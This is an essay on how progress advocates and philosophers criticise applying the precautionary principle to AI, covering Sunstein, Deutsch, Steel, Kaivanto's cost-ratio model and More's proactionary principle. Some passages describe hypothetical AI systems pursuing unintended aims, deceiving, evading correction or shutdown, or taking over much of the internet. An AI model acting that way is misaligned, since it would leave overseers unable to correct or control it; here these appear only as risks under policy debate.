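# Critiques of the precautionary principle applied to AI by progress advocates

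## The precautionary principle and the people who oppose it

The precautionary principle holds that a serious possible harm can justify protective action before the scientific evidence for it is complete. The principle developed in environmental policy. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea, worried about their fisheries, adopted a version of it to regulate pollutants, and it later shaped European policy on genetically modified crops (Turner and Hartzell, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, 2004). Supporters often cite asbestos, the opening example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Regulators disregarded the danger because no one had proven that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

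Progress advocates oppose applying the precautionary principle to artificial intelligence. They are writers, economists and technologists who hold that technological and economic progress is the main source of human welfare, and that societies can lose it. They object that the principle covers the harms a new technology might cause but omits the harms of going without it, such as deaths from a disease that a blocked technology would have cured.

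*Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, an opinion piece Kyler wrote in August 2026, argues that because the consequences of AI are dangerously unknown, its developers should carry the burden of proof, with rigorous evaluation before any damage occurs. Kyler, who directs an environmental group on the Georgia coast, took this rule from environmental policy.

In September, Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* made the opposite demand, that those who predict an AI disaster prove their claims, because the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The article's model is the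 Manhattan Project, where physicists asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would dissipate the energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later.

Kyler asks for proof of safety, whereas the article asks for proof of danger. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example for the article's side because the physicists had evidence of safety before they detonated anything, which is roughly what Kyler wants from AI developers. Their theory was good enough to settle the question on paper. Nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI, and much of the dispute is about what to do without one.

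### Weak and strong precaution

Most of the wording of the precautionary principle comes from two texts from the 1990s with very different requirements, though people on both sides speak of "the" principle as if it were a single rule.

In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro proclaimed the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, states should apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". For "threats of serious or irreversible damage", the principle states that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for ...".

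Principle 15 states a weak form of precaution, in which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. It rules out that one argument and requires very little else. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions at all still conforms to the text, so long as they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. A government could decline to act because the measure costs too much and still comply. The drafters probably aimed it only at people who wanted to delay limits on greenhouse gases until all the evidence was in.

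The other text came out of a weekend meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group, brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives their full statement, which includes this sentence: "When an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment ..." Critics have objected most to another sentence, which says that whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

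Wingspread drops the requirement that harm be serious or irreversible, along with the condition about cost. Most importantly, it shifts the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity. Critics and supporters alike treat it as the model of strong precaution, under which an activity must stop until its proponent shows that it is safe. The statement does not quite require this, since it never mentions stopping and asks decision-makers to examine a full range of alternatives. But placing the burden of proof on the proponent naturally implies that the activity waits until that burden is met, and SEHN's commentary describes proponents as vouching for the "harmlessness" of what they do.

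How severe a reversed burden of proof is depends on the standard of proof. Opponents have often read it as a demand for absolute certainty, which would halt all innovation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a misconception, because the proponent only has to show safety up to some threshold, instead of the public having to show harm up to some threshold. The entry also reports an argument for the reversal based on incentives rather than caution. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to investigate dangers, while one that may sell the product until someone proves it dangerous has a reason not to look. That seems a real advantage, but it doesn't settle what the threshold should be, and without a stated threshold a reversed burden can mean anything from a routine product test to a permanent ban.

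### The three parts of a precautionary rule

Because the wordings vary so much, philosophers have looked for a structure they share. Neil Manson, whose analysis Turner and Hartzell take up, found three parts in every version: how bad the harm must be (the damage condition), how much evidence must link the activity to the harm (the knowledge condition), and what people should then do (the remedy). The economist Alan Randall put the same idea into a formula, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces: given evidence stronger than E that an activity raises a threat more serious than T, invoke a remedy more potent than R. Specifying E, T, and R produces a particular version of the principle.

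Lawyers have already applied the precautionary principle to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists do not agree on the probability. The most extreme version of the principle is what Manson calls the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophic harm is enough evidence to justify precautions.

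| Rule | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Short of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, with no delay on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causal links unproven | Precautionary measures of no stated kind; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
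| Druzin and colleagues | Human extinction | A risk above zero, of no agreed size | Regulation by states |
| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Varies with the case |

The evidence requirement causes the most trouble. If the slightest indication of harm is enough to trigger the principle, it applies to every activity. If the principle requires solid evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. They doubt that any wording avoids it, and they conclude that making the principle more precise always makes it less plausible. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is more hopeful. He argues that users of the principle should adjust its three parts to one another, choose the cheapest adequate remedy, and reject any version that would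 also forbid the remedy it recommends. The last test is meant to answer the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option, including precaution itself.

Remedies differ in kind as well as in strength. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds: abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm while the activity continues, and repairing the damage afterwards. For AI, these might be deciding not to train a model, building safeguards into it, strengthening defences against cyberattack outside it, and setting up a liability fund. Repair is possible only if some people survive the harm. Critics who attack "precaution" in general are usually attacking abstention, which gives up the most.

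### The progress movement and its allies

The progress movement got its first name in July 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called in *The Atlantic* for a discipline of "Progress Studies". By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. *We need a new science of progress* (2019), Cowen's extract from the article on Marginal Revolution, says that knowledge about progress is scattered. Someone who wants to know how to select and train talented students, for instance, must search psychometrics, sociology, anthropology and economics, whose scholars may not attend the same conferences. The article proposed a research programme to speed progress up. Collison later listed the magazine *Works in Progress* among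 the things that had followed from it.

Jason Crawford, a former software engineer and startup founder, has done much to turn the research programme into a movement. He founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit, and calls his philosophy techno-humanism. In Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he argues that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, not good in themselves. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a published exchange between Crawford and Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, compares his movement with effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the worry about human extinction from AI comes. Crawford said that effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while his own side sees it as fragile because most inventive periods in history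 were brief and then died out. If progress is fragile, a restriction might help to end it rather than just delay it by some years.

The movement cites stagnation as evidence of fragility. In Roots of Progress' *Technological stagnation*, Crawford defines stagnation as progress slower than at its peak between the late 1800s and the mid-1900s. The claim concerns the overall pace of progress, so a new cancer drug does not refute it. Roots of Progress' *Clarifications on tech stagnation* narrows the claim to technology and economic growth in rich countries, since India and China have done very well over the past fifty years. Crawford suspects several causes, including bureaucratic research funding, over-regulation and a culture that has turned against progress. Precaution could account for some of the over-regulation and perhaps some of the cultural change, which makes it one cause among several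 even on the movement's own diagnosis.

Members of the movement agree on little beyond the belief that science, technology and growth are good and that there should be more of them. Crawford counts libertarians, left-leaning "supply-side progressives" and right-leaning advocates of "American dynamism" among them. His position on AI is milder than the movement's reputation. He wants developers to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards, and he favours work that reduces the risk of rare disasters. He opposes requiring an agency to approve each system, especially an agency that believes its job is to make sure that systems are "proven safe". He therefore objects to the strong form of precaution but not the weak form. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the movement's online forum, goes further and argues that safety is part of progress and that people should pursue it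 before accidents happen as well as after.

Other critics of precaution are allies of the movement but don't belong to it. Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, defends permissionless innovation, the default that people may try a new technology without prior approval while society deals with harms as they appear. This is similar to the philosopher Max More's proactionary principle, which requires that the harms and lost benefits caused by restrictions also be counted. *What is Progress Studies?* (2019), a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a libertarian technology-policy blog that Thierer has long written for, welcomed Cowen and Collison's proposal within weeks but doubted that the field would ever be an exact science. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, shares Thierer's dislike of precautionary regulation, but it wants the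 state to fund research and promote industry. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published a techno-optimist manifesto in 2023. He has a financial stake in the outcome and a more combative tone; *Asterisk* ran the exchange with Crawford under a line expressing the hope that Andreessen would not read it "and polarize everyone again". A good reply to Andreessen may not address Crawford's position.

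### The AI safety claim

All of these critics have to answer the same argument. The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a human can, and they may go on to build systems more capable than any human. Such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended, and it might be able to evade their attempts to correct it or switch it off. With most technologies, people notice a mistake and fix it, but a mistake with such a system might leave them unable to fix it, perhaps permanently.

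Those who make this argument disagree about how likely the outcome is. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Miotti shares their alarm and calls for a worldwide ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Druzin and colleagues write that most experts who give the warning consider the probability unclear rather than high, and think it would be imprudent to ignore the risk.

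Three terms describe the harm. An irreversible harm is one that later action cannot undo, such as the loss of a species. A tail risk is an outcome that has a low or unknown probability but would cause very large harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Every existential catastrophe is therefore irreversible, but many irreversible harms are not existential. A tail risk may be neither, such as a pandemic that kills tens of millions of people but leaves the survivors able to rebuild.

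The term "tail risk" fits the AI case only for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely or cannot estimate its probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a catastrophe, so it can oppose the technology on ordinary cost-benefit grounds and does not need the precautionary principle. The principle matters most to people in the position Druzin and colleagues describe, who want to act even though they cannot say how likely the disaster is.

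## The objection that the principle contradicts itself

In the law review article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argued that strong precaution cannot guide people who want to act without knowing the odds of a disaster, because it forbids every option, including precaution itself. This differs from the usual criticism, which is that precaution leads to bad outcomes. Sunstein made the argument again in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005).

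### Every option carries a risk

Sunstein starts from a strong reading of the principle, under which regulators must act against any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Some advocates have wanted a rule this strong. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee in 2002 that governments should prevent a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

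Regulation also creates risks of its own. It may deprive people of a benefit. A government that tests new drugs for years protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. Regulation may also replace one hazard with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products, many of the likely substitutes were known carcinogens. The agency's head worried that a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would force local suppliers to close and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic.

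Regulation carries plausible risks too, so the strong rule forbids it as well as inaction. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, a later version of the argument, Sunstein writes that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". Even a small risk from regulation is enough for his argument, whether or not it is as large as the risks of doing nothing, because the strong rule has a very low threshold and no way of comparing the risks that meet it.

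Sunstein argues that many people find the principle helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks. Losing something hurts people more than gaining the same thing pleases them, which psychologists call loss aversion. They see deaths from a new drug as a loss, but the deaths it would have prevented as a missed gain. Many people also believe that nature is basically benign and that danger comes from human interference, so a new technology looks riskier to them than the disease or hunger it might relieve.

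This creates a difficulty for progress advocates who say both that the principle is incoherent and that it causes stagnation, because a rule that forbids everything also forbids stagnation. Sunstein sees the problem and asks whether the principle wouldn't also require precautions against a poorer future. The two complaints are consistent only if he is right that regulators apply the principle to the risks they notice, which are mostly the risks of new things. But then the fault lies in regulators' habits, and a regulator with different habits could cite the same principle to demand faster drug approval.

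### Deutsch turns the principle on itself

The physicist David Deutsch makes a related argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He writes that past civilisations were so poor and ignorant that their caution about innovation was perverse. People who favour caution today assume that our civilisation is an exception, and Deutsch asks how they can be sure. We may have dangerous gaps in our knowledge and too little wealth to deal with an unforeseen problem. Anyone who follows the principle consistently should therefore choose innovation, the policy that "would always have been salutary in the past".

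Sunstein's argument ends in a stalemate, but Deutsch reaches a recommendation by adding a premise about history. His recommendation depends mostly on that premise, because we can't be sure that either innovating or holding back is safe, and uncertainty alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The record of past innovation might give a reason. But that record is biased on the question of extinction, because nobody would have survived to record an invention that killed everyone.

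Deutsch's argument also leaves open which innovations to pursue. A better way to check whether an AI system is safe would be an innovation, and his argument supports developing that as much as developing a more capable system. His point about standing still is harder to dismiss, because a poorer and more ignorant society has fewer ways to deal with an asteroid or a new plague, and a precautionary rule ought to count that as a risk.

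### A strong rule applied to AI

A post on Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's objection to AI. The post notes that AI has already sped up vaccine development and made it possible to model protein folding, and that regulators who throttle AI would forgo further benefits of this kind. A strong precautionary rule would forbid a company from building an advanced system that might escape human control, because nobody has shown that it won't. The rule would also forbid a government from stopping the company, because the system might prevent deaths and nobody has shown that it wouldn't. The post concludes that nobody can currently judge which loss would be worse, though it still endorses "better safe than sorry" as decent advice when experts talk of an apocalypse.

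How much this objection weakens the case for AI safety rules depends on which harm triggers them. Under the Wingspread statement, any threat to health is enough, so a delayed medicine triggers the rule as readily as a rogue AI does. Druzin and colleagues are concerned with human extinction. Delaying a medicine by ten years may lead to many deaths, but it doesn't end the species, so a rule about extinction can require a government to restrict AI without contradicting itself. The lives lost to the delay still matter, but the government would need a different rule to take them into account.

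A critic could reply that forgoing AI might also lead to extinction, for example in an engineered pandemic that only an advanced AI could have stopped. If bare possibility is enough evidence, as it is under Manson's catastrophe principle, the reply succeeds and the rule again forbids both developing AI and forgoing it. To avoid this, an extinction rule has to demand more than bare possibility, and its defenders have to show that there is better evidence that AI would lead to extinction than that forgoing it would.

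### What the objection leaves standing

Sunstein directs his argument only at strong precaution. He calls the weak versions "unobjectionable and important", because they answer people who want certainty before accepting any protective measure. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. Druzin and colleagues find the same attitude among opponents of AI regulation, who use scientific disagreement as a reason to ignore calls for it. Weak precaution rules out that reason without contradicting itself, because it doesn't require anyone to stop anything.

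For the weak form, Sunstein wants regulators to match their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose a risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This approach works well for a harm that gives plenty of warning, but less well for an AI takeover if the first strong evidence would be the takeover itself. Sunstein later proposed a separate rule for catastrophes.

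Falling back on weak precaution has another problem, which Steel describes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* as part of what he calls the dilemma objection. The objection holds that weak precaution is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty, and that strong precaution is incoherent. Steel wants a version that is neither trivial nor incoherent, and he first rejects some easy ways to get one. One is to ignore any risk that falls below a fixed level of evidence, which fails because the harm from a precaution may reach that level too. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, so that antibiotics before surgery count as a precaution against infection and the risk of resistant bacteria is ignored. Steel sees no justification for leaving a plausible and significant harm out of the decision.

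He also rejects defending the principle on the grounds that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Passing a regulation is an act, so a government that blocks a technology harms the people who needed it. Progress advocates could make the same argument about patients waiting for a cure.

Steel's own answer is proportionality, which combines the two earlier tests. Consistency means that no version of the principle may forbid its own remedy, and efficiency means that regulators should choose the cheapest remedy that passes the consistency test. Under the version he favours, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could lead to catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way.

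Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* shows how Steel applies this to climate change. Climate change triggers the rule because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. The regulator then applies the same rule to the remedy, a carbon tax. An effective tax would lower world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which is expensive but not catastrophic, so the rule recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

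Some proposals about AI do less well on the same test. If severe harm to many millions of people is a catastrophe, then a worldwide ban lasting decades might be one, because it could plausibly deny that many people a cure. The ban would then fail the consistency condition. A six-month pause, or a requirement to test models before release, would probably pass. Supporters of the long ban could make it pass by raising the harm condition to extinction. Steel's conditions remove the contradiction, but supporters of precaution must accept either a milder remedy or a rule that covers fewer harms.

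Manson objects that Steel never clearly defines a catastrophe or explains how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The AI case supports his objection, because whether the principle supports a long ban depends on how catastrophe is defined.

### Regulation as a choice between two errors

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, the Lancaster University economist Kaivanto (2025) compares losses directly, so he does not need to define catastrophe. He treats a regulator as someone who must sort innovations into harmful and harmless ones using imperfect evidence, much as a doctor sorts patients with an unreliable test. The regulator can mistakenly block a harmless innovation (a type I error) or allow a harmful one (a type II error). The losses from a type I error include the innovation's forgone benefits.

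The expected cost ratio compares these errors, weighting each by the probability that the innovation is harmless or harmful:

expected cost ratio = (probability harmless × extra cost of wrongly blocking) ÷ (probability harmful × extra cost of wrongly allowing)

The "extra cost" is the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right decision in the same situation. A low ratio favours blocking the innovation and a high ratio favours allowing it.

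The decision also depends on how much the regulator can learn from studies. Kaivanto measures this with d′ ("d-prime"), the number of standard deviations between the average scores of harmful and harmless innovations. When d′ is zero, studies are no better than chance at telling the two apart. When it is 0.2, a study that compares one of each identifies the harmful one about 56% of the time.

If the ratio is low enough, almost no study result would justify allowing the innovation, so the regulator should block it now. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If the ratio is high enough, almost no result would justify blocking the innovation, so the regulator should allow it. In between, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. Kaivanto states a cut-off only for a d′ of zero, where it is 1. The other thresholds in the table are calculated from his formulas,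 using the tolerance in his illustrations, which is about a 0.3% chance that a study would point the other way.

| d′ | Red light | Wait and monitor | Go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Below 1 | No range | Above 1 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.56 | 0.56 to 1.77 | Above 1.77 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.22 | 0.22 to 4.5 | Above 4.5 |
| 1 | Below 0.04 | 0.04 to 26 | Above 26 |

The middle range shrinks as the science gets worse. Poor evidence alone is not a reason to wait, because waiting gains little. If better studies are on the way, Kaivanto adds the value of deciding later to the loss from wrongly allowing the innovation.

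In an invented case with d′ at 0.2, a company wants to sell hospitals an AI system that has a 10% chance of being harmful. Blocking it would forgo $2 billion in benefits if it is harmless, and allowing it would cause $40 billion in damage if it is harmful. The ratio is (0.9 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 40), or 0.45, which is a red light.

Now suppose the ban has a side effect of the kind Sunstein describes. Some hospitals turn to unapproved tools, which do $1 billion of damage whether or not the company's system is harmful. Wrongly blocking the system now costs $3 billion, and correctly blocking it saves only $39 billion. The ratio rises to 0.69, so the regulator should wait and monitor. The ban's side effect changes the decision but doesn't prevent the regulator from reaching one. This answers the charge of paralysis more directly than Steel's reply does, because it lets the regulator weigh the two risks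 against each other instead of asking whether each one crosses a threshold.

The result is sensitive to the probability of harm. In the original case, if the chance of harm is 2% instead of 10%, the ratio is 2.45 and the system should go ahead. Two people who agree about every cost could therefore disagree about whether to ban the system or sell it freely. Better evidence would help. At a d′ of 0.5, both ratios fall in the middle range, so both people should wait and monitor. Kaivanto uses the opposite case to explain political polarisation. People who don't trust the science behave as though d′ were zero, which leaves no middle range.

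The ratio also depends on the measure, so a ban and a testing requirement would have different ratios for the same AI system. Kaivanto would have the regulator choose the measure with the highest net benefit among those that qualify for a red light, and choose none if none has a positive net benefit.

### Compatible principles, and where the model stops

European industrial groups have campaigned since 2013 for an innovation principle, under which EU institutions would fully assess and address the effect of their proposals on innovation. Kaivanto finds the weak forms of this principle and the precautionary principle compatible, because each requires the regulator to weigh the harm of wrongly blocking a technology against the harm of wrongly allowing it. He finds the strong forms incompatible, because each treats some value as beyond any trade-off. He classes ITIF's innovation principle as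 a strong form, the mirror image of the most extreme precaution.

Kaivanto therefore requires every cost to be finite, including the cost of extinction. Anyone who gives extinction an infinite cost gets a ratio of zero and must block every system that has any chance of causing it, no matter what the system might cure. If the cost is very large but finite, a system can still be allowed when the probability of extinction is small enough. How small depends on the costs, so Kaivanto also rejects ignoring every risk below some fixed probability.

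He concedes that interest groups will fight over the numbers. For AI catastrophe, the probability estimate alone could decide the outcome. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and someone who puts the chance at one in a million would get ratios that differ by a factor of more than 100,000, even if they agreed about everything else.

For AI products with a known use, Kaivanto sees promise in regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months. The limits on time and scale cap the damage a harmful product can do. This keeps the ratio in the wait-and-monitor range while the regulator and the firm learn how harmful each error would be. Britain's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in 2024, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox.

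Kaivanto thinks sandboxes are ill suited to foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build chatbots and many other products. A regulator can list the main ways a diagnostic tool might fail, but nobody can list everything people will do with a foundation model, especially when some users are careless or malicious. Without a list of uses, the regulator cannot work out how bad either error would be. Foundation models can also run on local machines and spread easily across borders, which makes a limit on scale hard to enforce. Kaivanto says any case for sandboxing them would need a different theory from his.

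The same problem affects the rest of his model. If nobody can estimate the harm from wrongly allowing a foundation model, nobody can calculate its expected cost ratio, so the method works best for the AI products that worry safety advocates least. A regulator could still test whether the decision changes under a range of assumptions, from the worst plausible damage to the largest plausible benefit. The decision might stay the same for a hospital tool, but it would almost certainly change for a frontier model, and the regulator would again have to argue about how likely a catastrophe is.

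## The proactionary principle and permissionless innovation

Kaivanto's model has no built-in preference between allowing a technology and blocking it, whereas the philosopher Max More's proactionary principle makes freedom to innovate the default. More's principle requires anyone who proposes a restriction to justify it and account for the losses it would cause. Other critics of precaution have since written their own versions, and Thierer recommends More's by name as the default for AI policy.

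### How More wrote the principle

The principle grew out of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute organised in 2004. More chaired the institute, which promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to escape biological limits such as ageing. The keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. They criticised the precautionary principle and decided it needed a replacement.

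More's 2004 first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* sets out seven rules under a short general statement. The expanded version he wrote in July 2005, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), lists ten component rules, although it gives the number as nine. In November he asked the institute's mailing list to comment on an "almost-final" version, also titled *The Proactionary Principle* (2005).

| Subject | First draft | July 2005 | November 2005 |
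| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burden of proof | On those who propose restrictions | Same | Same |
| Objectivity | Use available science and allow for biases | Adds explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and audits | Same |
| Lost opportunities | Count them, along with the risks of substitutes | Adds a comparison of all reasonable alternatives, including no action | Adds interactions between factors |
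| Triage | A separate rule | A separate rule | Part of the rule on priorities |
| Openness and simplicity | No rule | New | Kept |
| Renewal | No rule | New | Kept |
| Respect for people's own trade-offs | No rule | No rule | New |

More raises six objections to the precautionary principle. He says it assumes the worst case, distracts people from established dangers, treats regulation as harmless, ignores the benefits of technology, puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, and conflicts with the common law, under which people are liable for injuries in proportion to how foreseeable the injuries were. He writes that if earlier societies had applied the principle widely, we would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

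More knows that the precautionary principle has weak and strong forms, and he quotes the Rio Declaration, but he concludes that every version is inadequate. His objections fit the strong form much better than the weak one. The Rio text does not treat regulation as harmless, and its condition that measures be cost-effective is close to something More requires.

More's rule on the burden of proof is the Wingspread rule with the parties reversed, and it has the same gap, because he never says how much proof a restriction needs. If he means conclusive proof of danger, the principle would block nearly every safety rule written before an accident, but if a reasonable case is enough, it would allow many AI regulations.

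### What the component rules require

The July text is most detailed on objectivity. Decision-makers should state their forecasts and how they reached them, pick experts with no stake in the outcome, appoint a devil's advocate, and have a panel review the work. This is good advice for almost any regulator, but it's hard to follow for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) because many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that build them. More also wants regulators to evaluate risk according to "available science", which doesn't help much when scientists have no agreed probability for the risk.

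Symmetrical treatment means judging technological risks on the same basis as natural ones. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who showed that almost all of our exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones, although people mostly fear synthetic ones. The rule corrects the bias toward nature that Sunstein describes. Under this rule, a regulator must give full weight to the diseases AI might cure, and must give a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI killing everyone as much attention as the same chance of an asteroid doing so.

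Under the rule of proportionality, regulators should consider a restriction only if the possible impact has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also has benefits, they should discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. Any restriction should be proportionate to the probable effects.

Two further rules rank threats. Triage puts known and proven threats to health and the environment ahead of hypothetical ones. Prioritization ranks risks to "human and other intelligent life" above risks to other species, and threats to human health above purely environmental threats. It also ranks immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent impacts above transient ones. In the first draft, prioritization covered only the choice among measures to restrict innovation. The July text extends it to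 any measure against unwanted side effects, so a regulator would compare a ban with alternatives such as more research on safeguards.

Renewal requires a trigger that makes decision-makers revisit a decision once conditions may have changed significantly. Conditions might take decades to change that much for a bridge but only months for frontier AI. The rule applies to permissions as well as restrictions, so a government that let a company deploy a system would also have to revisit that choice.

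### Extinction risk under More's rules

A regulator who applied these rules to the claim that AI might kill everyone would first run into trouble with proportionality. Extinction is severe enough, but More gives no figure for a "significant" probability. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would surely qualify, and one in a million probably wouldn't. More also doesn't say what people should do if they can't put a probability on the risk. If the risk does qualify, the discount for adaptation doesn't apply, because people can't adapt to extinction.

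The regulator must then rank the risk against others. Triage lowers the rank of AI takeover because it is hypothetical, while cancer is a known and proven threat. The preference for immediate and more certain threats also lowers it, at least for anyone who thinks a takeover is distant or unlikely. The priority for human life raises it above threats to wildlife and the like, but not above cancer, which also kills people. The priority for irreversible impacts raises it further, because a society can recover from an epidemic but not from extinction.

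Max More tells decision-makers to prefer the measure with the highest "expectation value" by giving priority to more certain threats and to irreversible impacts. But expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so maximising it can require giving priority to a less certain threat if that threat is large enough.

Take an invented case in which a government can afford one of two measures. A vaccination programme is certain to save 10,000 lives. A testing regime for AI would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, the testing regime saves, in expectation:

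8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000 lives

Expected value and irreversibility favour the testing regime, while certainty and triage favour the vaccines. The July text doesn't say which should win.

The November text doesn't clearly settle it either. There, More moves triage into the list of priorities as item (d), just before item (e), which covers expected value, certainty and irreversibility. If the items are in order of importance, known diseases come before AI extinction whatever the expected values are. If the list is only a set of things to consider, the conflict remains. He introduces the list with "prioritize decision criteria as follows", which could mean either, and he doesn't explain how the list relates to proportionality.

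Two of the later rules support the safety side's argument. The rule on openness requires decision-makers to consider the interests of everyone who might be affected, which in the case of human extinction means everyone alive. The November rule on trade-offs would let people weigh risks for themselves "whenever feasible". A patient can do this with an experimental drug, but nobody can accept or refuse a risk of human extinction for themselves alone. Governments that want to license frontier AI and companies that oppose licensing could therefore both cite More's text.

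### More's own view of AI

More has since applied his thinking to AI several times. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than the newest version of ChatGPT. Cannon (2023), in *AI Apocalypse*, summarises More's reply, the essay "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". More called the pause "a terrible idea". He thought that China and Russia were unlikely to comply, that hardware would accumulate and make progress more sudden once the pause ended, and that research on disease and life extension would suffer.

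He did accept some precautions. He opposed connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems, wanted reasonable transparency, and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. That preference is a large concession, because safety advocates fear general AI most.

A second essay that year, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", argued that the probability of disaster is small. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, reports that More borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan. The AI would have to be really intelligent, agentic (able to pursue goals), able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. If a disaster requires all eight conditions and they are independent, its probability is the product of theirs. At 50% each, for example, that is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

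Wood objects that disaster could come by several routes, such as a design flaw, a hack, or an unforeseen interaction between AIs, each adding to the total risk. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each would give about a 19% chance that at least one leads to disaster. Under More's rule of proportionality, the choice between multiplying conditions and combining routes could decide whether a regulator may consider restrictions. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities also gives the wrong result if the conditions aren't independent. They probably aren't, since a deceptive AI that can improve itself is more likely to be uncontrollable than an AI chosen at random.

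In a comment under Wood's post, More admitted that he had been "uneasy" about multiplying and had ended up listing obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought this mostly suited the specific scenario of AI doom, but he agreed that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks. He wrote that the proactionary approach applies to all of them.

Wood also argued that regulation could tolerate mistakes that cause local harm but take a different approach to ruin, a loss after which no further choices or gains are possible. More answered that his principle starts with a presumption in favour of innovation but leaves room for caution. He wanted to avoid a central department of AI, which he expected to behave like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, his example of harmful regulation. He also warned that industries often capture their regulators. He preferred liability, product recalls and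 insurance.

Those remedies suit most AI products but are much weaker against extinction, which would leave no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. Liability might still reduce the risk, but only if smaller accidents came first and made companies more careful.

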